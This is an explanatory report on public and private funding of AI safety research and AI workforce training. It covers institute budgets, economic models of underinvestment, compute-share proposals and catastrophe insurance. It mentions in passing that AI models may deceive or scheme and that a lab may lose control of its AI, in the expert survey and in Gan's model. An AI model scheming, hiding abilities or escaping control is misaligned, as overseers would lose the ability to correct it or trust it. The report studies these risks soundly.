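# Public funding of AI safety research and AI workforce training

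## What governments fund and whom they hope to train

Governments fund artificial intelligence (AI) for many reasons, including economic growth, defence and science. Since 2023 several have also funded AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, secure and controllable and includes methods for testing them for danger. They also subsidise training in the hope that more people will be able to study AI, build it or use it at work. Politicians, companies and economists disagree about how to fund this work. Some want taxpayers to pay, some want the companies that develop AI to pay, and some would withhold money until a programme has shown that it works.

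Part of the safety money goes to government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models and does its own research on their risks. Its American counterpart, an arm of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence."

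Governments also fund outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million AISI programme with grants of up to £200,000, enough for 25 projects at the full amount. AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which offers computing access as well as grants.

Few universities can afford the chips needed for experiments on large models. The British government promised to expand its AI Research Resource, a pool of public computing, twentyfold, as Civil Service World reported in *Spending Review*. In the United States, a House committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 for a bill that would write the National AI Research Resource, a pilot since 2024, into law. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, worried that advanced research would otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's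 *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Both serve AI research in general, so their size is a poor guide to how much safety research they support.

Governments sometimes form public-private partnerships, in which they and companies both contribute money, computing, staff or teaching. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research started with £8.22 million from the state and an open invitation to industry to add more, Sims reported. The largest recent example is a planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The state is contributing £100 million, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Honouring these credits may cost the companies much less than their face value.

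The amount governments spend per trainee varies widely. Some money pays for short online courses, such as those of the UK's AI Skills Boost programme, and some goes to firms as match funding, a grant that covers a fixed share of a cost while the firm pays the rest. Scholarships and fellowships support one person for months or years. The British government's £2 billion AI plan for 2026–27 to 2029–30 includes new AI courses from universities and businesses, AI fellowships and an AI talent scholarship, according to Highways Magazine. IT Brief UK reported a figure of £187 million for TechFirst, a separate digital skills programme.

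### Three groups behind the word "talent"

An official who promises more "AI talent" may have any of three groups in mind.

- **Safety researchers** do safety research. Someone who uses an AISI grant to find out how to stop people misusing a model belongs to this group.
- **AI specialists** build AI systems. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT, set aside £2 million for each of two new AI labs to hire at least ten doctoral students, which comes to £200,000 a student at most.
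- **AI-using workers** have other jobs and use AI in them. HM Treasury offered £30 million to English regional authorities for local AI partnerships, whose tasks include giving workers AI skills. Training of this kind, for people already in work, goes by the name of upskilling.

A scheme can succeed with one group and do nothing for the others. An accountant can learn to use an AI assistant in an afternoon, but teaching a million accountants to do so will not produce one more person able to design a test for dangerous capabilities. Doctoral training takes years, and its graduates can work wherever they like. If they join a company racing to build stronger models, the country gains AI specialists but possibly no safety researchers.

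Many safety researchers could work as AI specialists, often for more pay, so a programme that draws people into one kind of work may draw them out of the other. Government institutes face this competition directly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts a government needs for testing models could easily make more money in the private sector, as FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He suggested hiring them for temporary "tours of duty".

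Each group also needs its own measure of success. Earnings and jobs can be used for workers who use AI, but success for safety researchers means doing useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, which is much harder to observe. Legislation tends to group these aims together. On the same day that it approved the computing resource, the House committee approved one bill to expand AI education and workforce training at the National Science Foundation and another to train people who can build trustworthy AI. Roll Call also listed a bill on AI literacy in schools. A legislator could call all of these bills spending on AI skills, but no single result would show whether they had worked.

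### Terms from economics

Most arguments about this spending rest on a few ideas from economics.

A *public good* is something many people can use at once and that is hard to charge for, so markets supply too little of it. A published method for detecting hidden flaws in AI models is a public good because every developer and regulator can use it, whether or not they helped pay for it.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If a company sells access to a model and a customer uses it to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear a cost that neither the company nor the customer had to consider.

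A *spillover* is a benefit of research or training that goes to someone who didn't pay for it. An employer who teaches a clerk to use AI loses part of the benefit if the clerk leaves to work for a rival.

*Additionality* is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the programme. If 100 people finish a subsidised course and 70 of them would have paid for a similar one themselves, the programme has added 30 trained people.

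*Crowding out* happens when public money replaces private money that would have been spent anyway. If a company receives a grant for a safety team it had already budgeted for, it can spend its own money on something other than safety, and the grant then adds no safety research.

Public funding can also attract private money rather than crowd it out. DSIT (2025) estimated that each pound of public research and development spending in the UK brings in, on average, £2 of private spending and yields £8 of net benefit in the long run. Ministers can fairly cite this as a reason to fund research, but it is an average across fields from medicine to space, and the figures for safety research could easily be much higher or lower. A finding that helps everyone should spill over widely. But the leading AI companies are rich and have their own reasons to make models reliable, so the state is also more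 likely here to pay for work that would have happened anyway.

### How much governments spend

Britain's AISI had £66 million in the financial year 2025/26. Before the autumn of 2026, DSIT had provisionally planned £60 million for each of the four years to 2029/30, £240 million in all, to maintain the institute's current operations. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million.

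HM Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million would cover, although it specified three years for a smaller item in the same package, £23 million for research on the economics of AI. This makes AISI's annual funding hard to compare with spending in other countries. If the money is spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, AISI's funding would rise from £60 million a year to £100 million. If it is all spent in one year, funding would rise to £180 million and then return to £60 million. Spreading it over three years fits the way the department plans its research budgets, but the Treasury has not committed to doing so.

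The £120 million was one item in a much bigger package, which CNA put at around £600 million when the government first announced it. After the Budget, the industry association techUK counted more than £700 million, including over £415 million for AI security (*Budget Bytes*, 2026). Most of that £415 million is not for safety research. It includes £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence, which largely aim to use AI against threats, not to make AI systems controllable. AISI's share is under a third. Professional Security also noted £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents where AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) go wrong (*Budget comments*, 2026). That is closer to AI safety, though the unit is more like an accident investigation branch than a research programme.

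The American figures are smaller and less settled. CAISI's allocation has been $10 million a year for three fiscal years, while the models it has to test have grown far more capable. For fiscal 2026, Congress allowed it up to $10 million, within $55 million for AI research at its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. So $10 million understates what the US government spends on work related to AI safety, though it is a fair measure of funding for the body whose job is to test new models.

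In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill, also Obernolte's, that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more than $20 million but did not want a fight over the number to endanger the bill, Roll Call reported. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the larger sum. The bill would only permit the spending, and the centre would get none of the money until Congress also passed an appropriation.

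The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Republican majority's summary of its fiscal 2027 bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate amount for CAISSI. The fiscal 2026 deal gave NIST roughly $1.8 billion, so CAISSI's parent body may be facing a cut, if the two totals cover the same things. The opening pages of the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* give American competitiveness as the purpose of the AI research the bill would fund at NIST and other agencies. The bill has not become law. A stopgap measure funds the government until 11 December 2026, and the committee's chair had not announced when, or whether, its members would debate the bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

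In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that CAISSI's funding was about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. AISI's £60 million was worth about $80 million at the time, so the ratio evidently leaves out the new £120 million. If Britain spends that over three years, AISI's annual budget will be about thirteen times CAISSI's. CAISSI has also lost its director and is now to report informally to the White House.

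Other countries have set up institutes closer in scale to the American one. In its 2024 federal budget, Canada promised C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute and the same amount over four years to retrain workers whose jobs AI might affect. In late 2025 the Australian government committed A$29.9 million to an institute of its own.

These sums are small compared with what AI developers spend. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had operating expenses of more than $12 billion in 2025, according to CNA. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of CAISSI's annual budget in about seven hours and AISI's £60 million in two and a half days. The comparison is rough, because most of Anthropic's spending goes on building and running models and only some of it on safety, but it shows how much less money a public tester has than a company whose models it tests.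 Governments can find larger sums when they want to. The White House has pledged $5 billion to promote the use of AI in scientific research, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. That is 500 times CAISSI's budget, but the pledge is not for research on AI safety.

### Who wants whom to pay

Supporters of public funding argue that the state needs knowledge and staff independent of AI companies. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, rejected both refusing to build AI and leaving it to "the tech barons", and wants the government to shape the technology in the public interest, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. In the United States, Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government reviews of powerful models before release. He says outside testing organisations lack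 the capacity and security clearances to take the government's place, MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Such reviews would require a larger public budget, since the government would have to employ the reviewers.

Some argue that AI developers should pay to make their products safe because they create the risk and take the profit, much as a chemical plant pays to treat its waste. On this view, public funding looks like a subsidy to firms that don't need one. Industry has itself lobbied for public spending, which could weaken this argument or support it. techUK asked for a larger AISI budget before the Chancellor granted one, and OpenAI urged American policymakers to put more money into CAISI. A company may sincerely want a competent public tester whose verdict customers will trust, and may also be glad that someone else is paying for it.

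The British government has chosen joint funding as a compromise for its biosecurity lab. This brings in computing and models that a state could hardly buy at the same price, but critics fear that it makes public bodies depend on the companies they are supposed to examine.

The dispute over training is different, because few people object to workers learning new skills. Governments that subsidise it, including Britain's, present it as a way to share the gains from AI and protect people whose jobs are changing. Healey promised an approach "that doesn’t leave workers behind". Sceptics reply that employers and workers would have paid for much of the training themselves. They also object to funding the most highly skilled, because when very few people can do a job, extra money for it may mostly raise their pay. Kratsios's difficulty in hiring testers suggests that such people are already scarce.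 Other critics oppose neither kind of spending in principle. They want trials, or at least a credible comparison with people who did not take part, before governments expand schemes whose main reported achievement is the number of people who signed up.

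## The case for public spending on AI safety research

Supporters of public funding argue that companies will do less safety research than society needs, even if everyone running them means well. They accept that companies will do some without help. A model that insults customers or invents legal advice is hard to sell, and every large developer employs people to prevent that.

### Why companies may do too little

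A published safety method is a public good. The company that develops it pays the full cost but can't charge for most of the benefit, so it will probably spend much less on safety research than society would want. It could keep the method secret, but then its rivals couldn't use it to make their models safer.

Companies also leave other people to bear much of the harm their products cause. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, gives the example of someone using a model to make fake intimate images of another person. A company has less reason to pay to prevent harm that is spread across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source.

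Competition makes this worse. A developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Governments face a similar temptation if they think another country will press ahead.

Bengio and colleagues are cautious about all this, writing that market dynamics "may" set companies' incentives against the public interest. Several leading developers have adopted voluntary safety measures, but there is little evidence on whether these work in the long run. The passage on market failures doesn't estimate how much research goes undone, and the review recommends no policies. It does describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Research grants are among the mildest ways to act early, because a wasted grant does less harm than a bad law, and a successful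 grant produces some of the missing evidence.

Experts also disagree about how strongly competition pushes AI firms to take risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, one predicted that firms would release models even when they knew outsized harm was probable. A more hopeful comment in the study was that developers want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and need only a little coordination to do so. These individual remarks don't show what most of the experts thought.

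### Who pays when a model fails

A market can correct some of this by itself if the companies that lose money from accidents can pay for safer models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out how far that would go when one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use the model in a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives someone bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers but the provider's doesn't.

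The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency decides whether to pay for extra training with its own data, and finally the agencies compete for customers. More training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

The provider gains from safety only through the fees. A safer model saves the agencies money, but they keep part of the saving when they bargain, so the provider pays the full cost of its training and gets only part of the benefit. If it captures half the benefit, and the safety its data provides grows with the square root of the amount, Tsoy's formula for subscription fees implies that it will collect about a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's total profit, as long as the agencies also do some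 training. Together the agencies would be willing to pay the provider to do more, but they don't because each bargains alone.

The agencies err in the other direction, spending more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. They all have this incentive, but each one's gain is partly the others' loss. The resulting spending is too much for shareholders but may be good for the public, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers.

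The model supports subsidies only under certain conditions. If a government subsidises the provider, the provider does more training, but agencies that are still paying for their own training cut it by the same amount, so the chatbots end up no safer. This crowding out can happen without bad faith on anyone's part. While the agencies are still training, a subsidy to them would work better. Subsidising the provider makes the final product safer only once the agencies have stopped training altogether. Minimum safety standards and fines also raise safety in the model without using taxpayers' money, though they reduce profits, and a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market.

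Tsoy analyzes only lesser errors that more data can fix, not the catastrophic risks that many advocates of public funding worry about most. Private incentives to fund research on those risks are probably weaker. A travel agency that loses customers over bad advice has a reason to improve the advice, but no comparable reason to pay for research into whether a future model could help someone make a pathogen.

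### How much safety research there is

Published papers give some idea of how much safety research companies and universities already supply. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). This growth happened mostly without large public programmes.

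The growth is uneven, though. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers are about interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as their makers intend. Of 2,182 safety papers over the six years, only 28 mainly concern control of untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Politicians cite these dangers, among others, when they ask for money.

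That count of 28 surely understates the work under way. Silva gave each paper one main subject, judged from its title and abstract, and looked only at conference papers. Developers and government institutes often publish tests for dangerous capabilities in their own reports. Silva's purpose was to criticise the field's idea of safety as too narrow. About one safety abstract in nine mentions harm to people or social groups, and none names Black communities. Public funding for more of the same research would support the same narrow idea of safety.

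### What a 1% risk is worth

None of this establishes how much a government should spend. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) tried to estimate the amount using a method that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules. Jones considers the risk that AI will kill everyone and assumes that companies will build the technology regardless.

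US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, a person would pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year of US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger arrives once in the next ten to twenty years, the spending can be spread over that period, and Jones estimates that 5–10% of income a year would be justified. The calculation excludes any value for future generations. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

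Those percentages assume that the money removes the risk entirely, which is a lot to assume. Jones therefore multiplies three numbers to get the ratio of safety spending to consumption:

effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 180 is $10 million divided by the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. The 0.01 means that a 1% increase in safety spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level. Jones offers 0.01 as a plausible lower bound but has no data for it. If the true figure were a tenth as large, the answer would also be a tenth as large.

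A fuller model starts from a 1% risk, of which money can remove at most half. Spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. On these assumptions, the best amount to spend was 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It fell to 8.3% when Jones halved the risk and rose to 29.5% when he gave modest weight to future generations. He then ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0 to 2% along with the other main assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

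One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion, or 29,000 times the $10 million that CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) received in fiscal 2026. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a post on an online forum, argues that funding is short by more than three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold, which is the natural conclusion from Jones's work.

The fuller model's numbers look too high by the paper's own logic, at least in the January 2025 draft, which Jones marked as preliminary. Jones estimates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, yet spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost 158%. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but count ten years of spending as one. If it counted all ten, and nothing else changed, the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of lower risk,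 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The same correction to the short formula gives about 0.2% of GDP, or some $50 billion a year. The two results differ because they rest on different guesses about how well the money works.

A simple break-even test is enough for the budgets legislators are discussing. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The $100 million a year that Obernolte wanted for CAISI would pay for itself if each year's money lowered the chance of extinction by one in 34 million. I suspect most people who take the risk seriously would expect a competent testing body to achieve that. But nobody can measure a change that small, so nobody could distinguish a programme that achieved it from one that achieved nothing.

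### Could the money save more lives elsewhere?

The same arithmetic can be used to argue for spending the money on global health instead. Charity evaluators such as GiveWell estimate that malaria nets or medicine costing a few thousand dollars save a life in a poor country. At $5,000 a life, $100 million saves 20,000 people. To save as many on average with the same money, safety research would have to lower the risk of extinction by one in 400,000, counting all 8 billion people alive. That is about 85 times the reduction required when only American lives are counted. The malaria estimates also rest on trials, which are impossible for extinction.

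Supporters usually reply that safety research and malaria programmes don't compete for the same money. A finance ministry that refuses $100 million to a safety institute is unlikely to send it to a malaria programme. Governments already pay far more than $5,000 to save one of their own citizens when they regulate cars or drinking water, so safety research should have to be a better use of money than those regulations. This is a good answer for a finance minister, but it doesn't work for philanthropists, who can choose between the two causes.

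Supporters can also point out that extinction would prevent every later life. The more weight someone gives to future people, the better safety research looks compared with malaria nets. But the case then rests on a disputed ethical view as well as on a tiny probability that nobody can check. Jones left future generations out of the main calculation partly to show that the argument holds without them. Without them, though, safety research may not be a better use of money than malaria nets, unless the first few hundred million dollars of research work much better than the Jones model assumes.

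### What $10 million might buy

For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Of those who gave their background, about half were academics, most of the rest worked in industry or for non-profits, and only one worked mainly for a government.

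Respondents rated the areas they knew, about five each on average, for importance and tractability on scales from 1 to 5. Importance was how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. Tractability was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying their average scores for importance and tractability.

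| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Ratings per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
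| Access control and interface security | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Supply-chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
| Security of model weights | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |

The first five rows are the highest-ranked areas. Respondents thought the last three were important but did not expect $10 million to achieve much in them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments are well placed to fund these three areas, because the work needs larger sums over more years than other funders usually provide. This is one of the better arguments for government funding in particular. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model.

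The survey did not ask which areas were neglected, but O'Brien and colleagues concluded that tests for dangerous capabilities are underfunded relative to their importance. They had some grounds for this, as five of the 31 respondents who favoured such work wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that developers may have reason to understate what their models can do if a higher score would bring stricter rules. A company with that incentive is unlikely to be the best funder of tests for hidden abilities, although Anthropic and others have done some of this work.

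Still, the rankings should be read cautiously. The top area's perfect score for importance comes from three respondents. The invitations went first to people who had written important papers in each area, and few researchers will tell a potential funder that their own subject is unimportant or that $10 million would be wasted on it. Fifty-two of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. This shows that specialists can name projects they are ready to start, which is useful to a grant-maker, but it is weak evidence that the projects would improve safety. One respondent worried that better forecasts of new abilities would also help people build more capable models. And if there are too few qualified researchers, extra money may raise their pay without increasing their number.

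### Why the state?

Private donors already fund much of the research that O'Brien and colleagues describe, so a project can be worthwhile without needing public money. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has said that AI safety remains underfunded relative to the risks. It has also admitted that it was slow to see that more capable models had made technical safety work more worthwhile, though a government might have been slower. Supporters of public funding can answer that the field shouldn't depend on the judgement of a few rich donors.

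Supporters of public funding also argue that governments can get access that donors can't. Bengio and colleagues note that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies keep stronger models for internal use than they release. Outside scientists can't afford to repeat this work and can't see all of it. A government can buy computing for them and require companies to give them access through contracts or laws. Public employees can also read classified intelligence about weapons, which a university team usually can't. But these advantages mostly come from the state's legal powers, which a government could use without becoming the main funder of research.

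In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked for government help in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories believe that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control them. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they ask the American government to support international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated.

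The letter does not ask for a pause, and it names no sum of money or agency. "Support" could mean grants, diplomacy or both. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), published by CNN, describes it as a call to slow AI development so that safety can catch up. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories want the ability to brake if they need to. They also disagree among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing the tools before the government gets involved.

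The letter is best read as support for public spending on tools to check what AI developers are doing. Nobody can pace AI development across borders without such tools, and no single company gains much by inventing them. They would be a public good in the textbook sense, and their users would include governments, which might not trust a tool built by one of the companies. This argument doesn't extend to most other safety research. For example, the signatories' employers could easily pay for tests of their own models.

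A government could correct the market for that kind of work without paying for the research itself. It could require developers to set aside computing power for safety research or to insure against the harm they cause. It could also collect the money for the research from developers and choose the researchers itself. Jones ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax the specialised chips that AI runs on and spend the revenue on safety research.

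## The case for making AI developers pay for safety research

Many people who want more safety research think the companies building AI should pay for it, because whoever creates a risk should bear the cost of reducing it. If developers had to pay, they would raise their prices to cover the cost, so people who use AI would pay most of it and people who don't would pay little.

Research on the strongest models also requires access to those models, a lot of computing and staff who know how to train them, all of which developers already have. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to its stock-market filing, which Gan (2026) discusses in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Twenty-five percent of that would be about $1.4 billion, nearly 140 times what CAISSI has received in a year.

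Developers can also move staff faster than universities can train them. Anthropic recently moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, monitoring and compliance, and it is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Only some of these people will do safety research, but all of them will stop making models more capable, which a public grant can't achieve.

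The difficulty is writing a rule that gets companies to do research they would not have done anyway.

### A share of the research budget

The simplest rule would require developers to spend a fixed percentage of their research budgets on safety. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Unlike a fixed grant, this funding would grow with the industry. But companies could easily comply without doing more safety research, because "ethical use" covers a lot of work they already do, and they could move an engineer's salary to the safety budget without changing what the engineer does.

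Anthropic, at least, falls far short of a third when measured by computing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how developers divide their computing, and gives the company's own figures. About 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development during one week in July 2026 went to safety work, as Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Gan points out that this figure covers only one week and relies on best-effort labelling.

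In July 2023 OpenAI voluntarily pledged 20% of the computing it had secured up to then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge excluded chips OpenAI bought later, so the promised amount would have shrunk every year as a share of the company's computing. In May 2024 the two leaders of the team doing this research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised share. The pledge was not legally binding, and OpenAI published no accounts that would have let outsiders check whether it kept the pledge.

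### A share of computing

Regulators can count chips more easily than they can check budgets, so newer proposals would require developers to use a share of their computing for safety research. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the largest developers should use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group's main aim is to slow AI development, and safety research is one of two uses it proposes for the chips a slowdown would free. Companies could also donate the safety share to non-profit researchers.

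Current American policy is much weaker. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord promising to monitor their models and hire auditors. As Gan notes, the accord does not commit them to any set amount of computing power for safety research.

A company that gives more computing power to safety research has to take it from something else. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to work out where it should come from. The model's hypothetical lab starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research (work to make models more powerful), 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. At full speed, the lab would take 18 months to get from AI that can do all of a programmer's work to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything.

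During those months the lab may lose control of its AI for good, which is what Gan means by a catastrophe. Part of the danger builds up with every month the lab runs a dangerous model, and the rest comes from each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both parts from then on. If the lab slows its capability research, this knowledge has longer to accumulate before the most dangerous models arrive, but the lab also spends more months exposed at each level of capability.

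A regulator then tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible without delaying any capability by more than a year or cutting customers' services too much. In the main version, customers can lose services worth up to about two months of the 18-month average. The table shows the results when all the extra safety computing comes from computing that would have served customers.

| Plan | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
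|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Same shares throughout | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| One change of shares | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

Customers lose the same amount under each of the last three plans. Spending early works better because knowledge gained at the start protects the lab for the whole period. Customers also lose less when the lab takes some of their share early, because it has fewer chips and weaker models then. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would lower the 51% by less than one percentage point.

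If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the best plan lowers it to 14%. None of these figures is an estimate of the real danger. The 75% comes from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain. Gan derives the effectiveness of safety research from the same example, in which strict regulation lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates how much a month of safety research must achieve to produce it. The best plan cuts the accumulated danger by about half from either starting point because Gan assumes equally productive research in both cases.

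The benefit depends heavily on how productive safety research is. In one test, Gan made safety research a quarter as productive and left the underlying dangers unchanged. The chance of catastrophe at full speed was then 97.9%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowered it only to about 96.8%.

### Customers or capability research?

Gan's answer to who should give up computing for safety research depends on whether customers can use the research chips after the 18 months, when the lab no longer needs them for capability research. If customers can use all of them, their share of computing will jump from 45% to 95%. Any delay would postpone that increase, so the lab should take the computing for safety research from customers and finish on time. If customers can't use more than 45%, they lose less from a delay, and capability research should give up computing too.

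The break-even point, which Gan calls the funding threshold, is 63.5%. If customers can eventually use more than that share of the lab's computing, taking computing for safety research from them sacrifices fewer services for the same reduction in danger. Below that share, taking it from capability research does. At the margin, a point of computing from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than a point from customers, because it provides more time as well as more research. But compared with taking the point from customers, it loses them 68% more in services when they could use all the freed chips, and about 6% less when they could use none.

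Other assumptions can reverse this answer. The threshold falls to 43% if extra computing stays valuable to customers as they get more of it, and rises to 240% if its value drops off quickly. A threshold above 100% means that taking computing from capability research sacrifices less value, however much customers can use. Under Gan's rule, the computing for safety work should also come from capability research once that research takes more than about 64% of the lab's computing. At least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that the company should slow its capability work to fund more safety research. But that 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

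Gan measures what customers lose in services and leaves out prices, so the model doesn't show who would bear the financial cost. A lab that served fewer customers might lose revenue or raise its prices. Gan also assumes the regulator controls a single lab and observes its computing perfectly, while real labs compete and have reasons to hide what they do.

### Compulsory insurance

A company can lose no more than it owns, so if an accident would do a hundred times more damage than the developer could pay for, the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the accident. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes making the largest developers insure themselves against catastrophes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea, though it did not fund the article.

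An insurer that has to pay for disasters will want to prevent them. It can inspect companies, charge riskier ones more and refuse to cover those that ignore its rules. Insurers in other industries have also paid for safety research and encouraged clients to adopt the results. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident and may become careless. Insurers have sometimes set premiums too low to win business, or accepted superficial compliance from clients.

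Trout thinks the benefits are more likely to outweigh the drawbacks for catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers, where the market does least to make companies careful. Even then, the outcome depends on how the insurance is designed. Trout would like one specialist insurer to cover the few leading developers for disasters that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, it would be a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. The law would also ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they cover, because the company would then be insuring itself.

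A mutual of this kind could also pay for shared research that no single developer has enough reason to fund. If one insurer covers all the leading developers, it can expect lower claims from a method that makes every model safer. It can pay for the research from premiums, so no member benefits without contributing. Trout expects no such insurer to appear unless governments require developers to buy cover.

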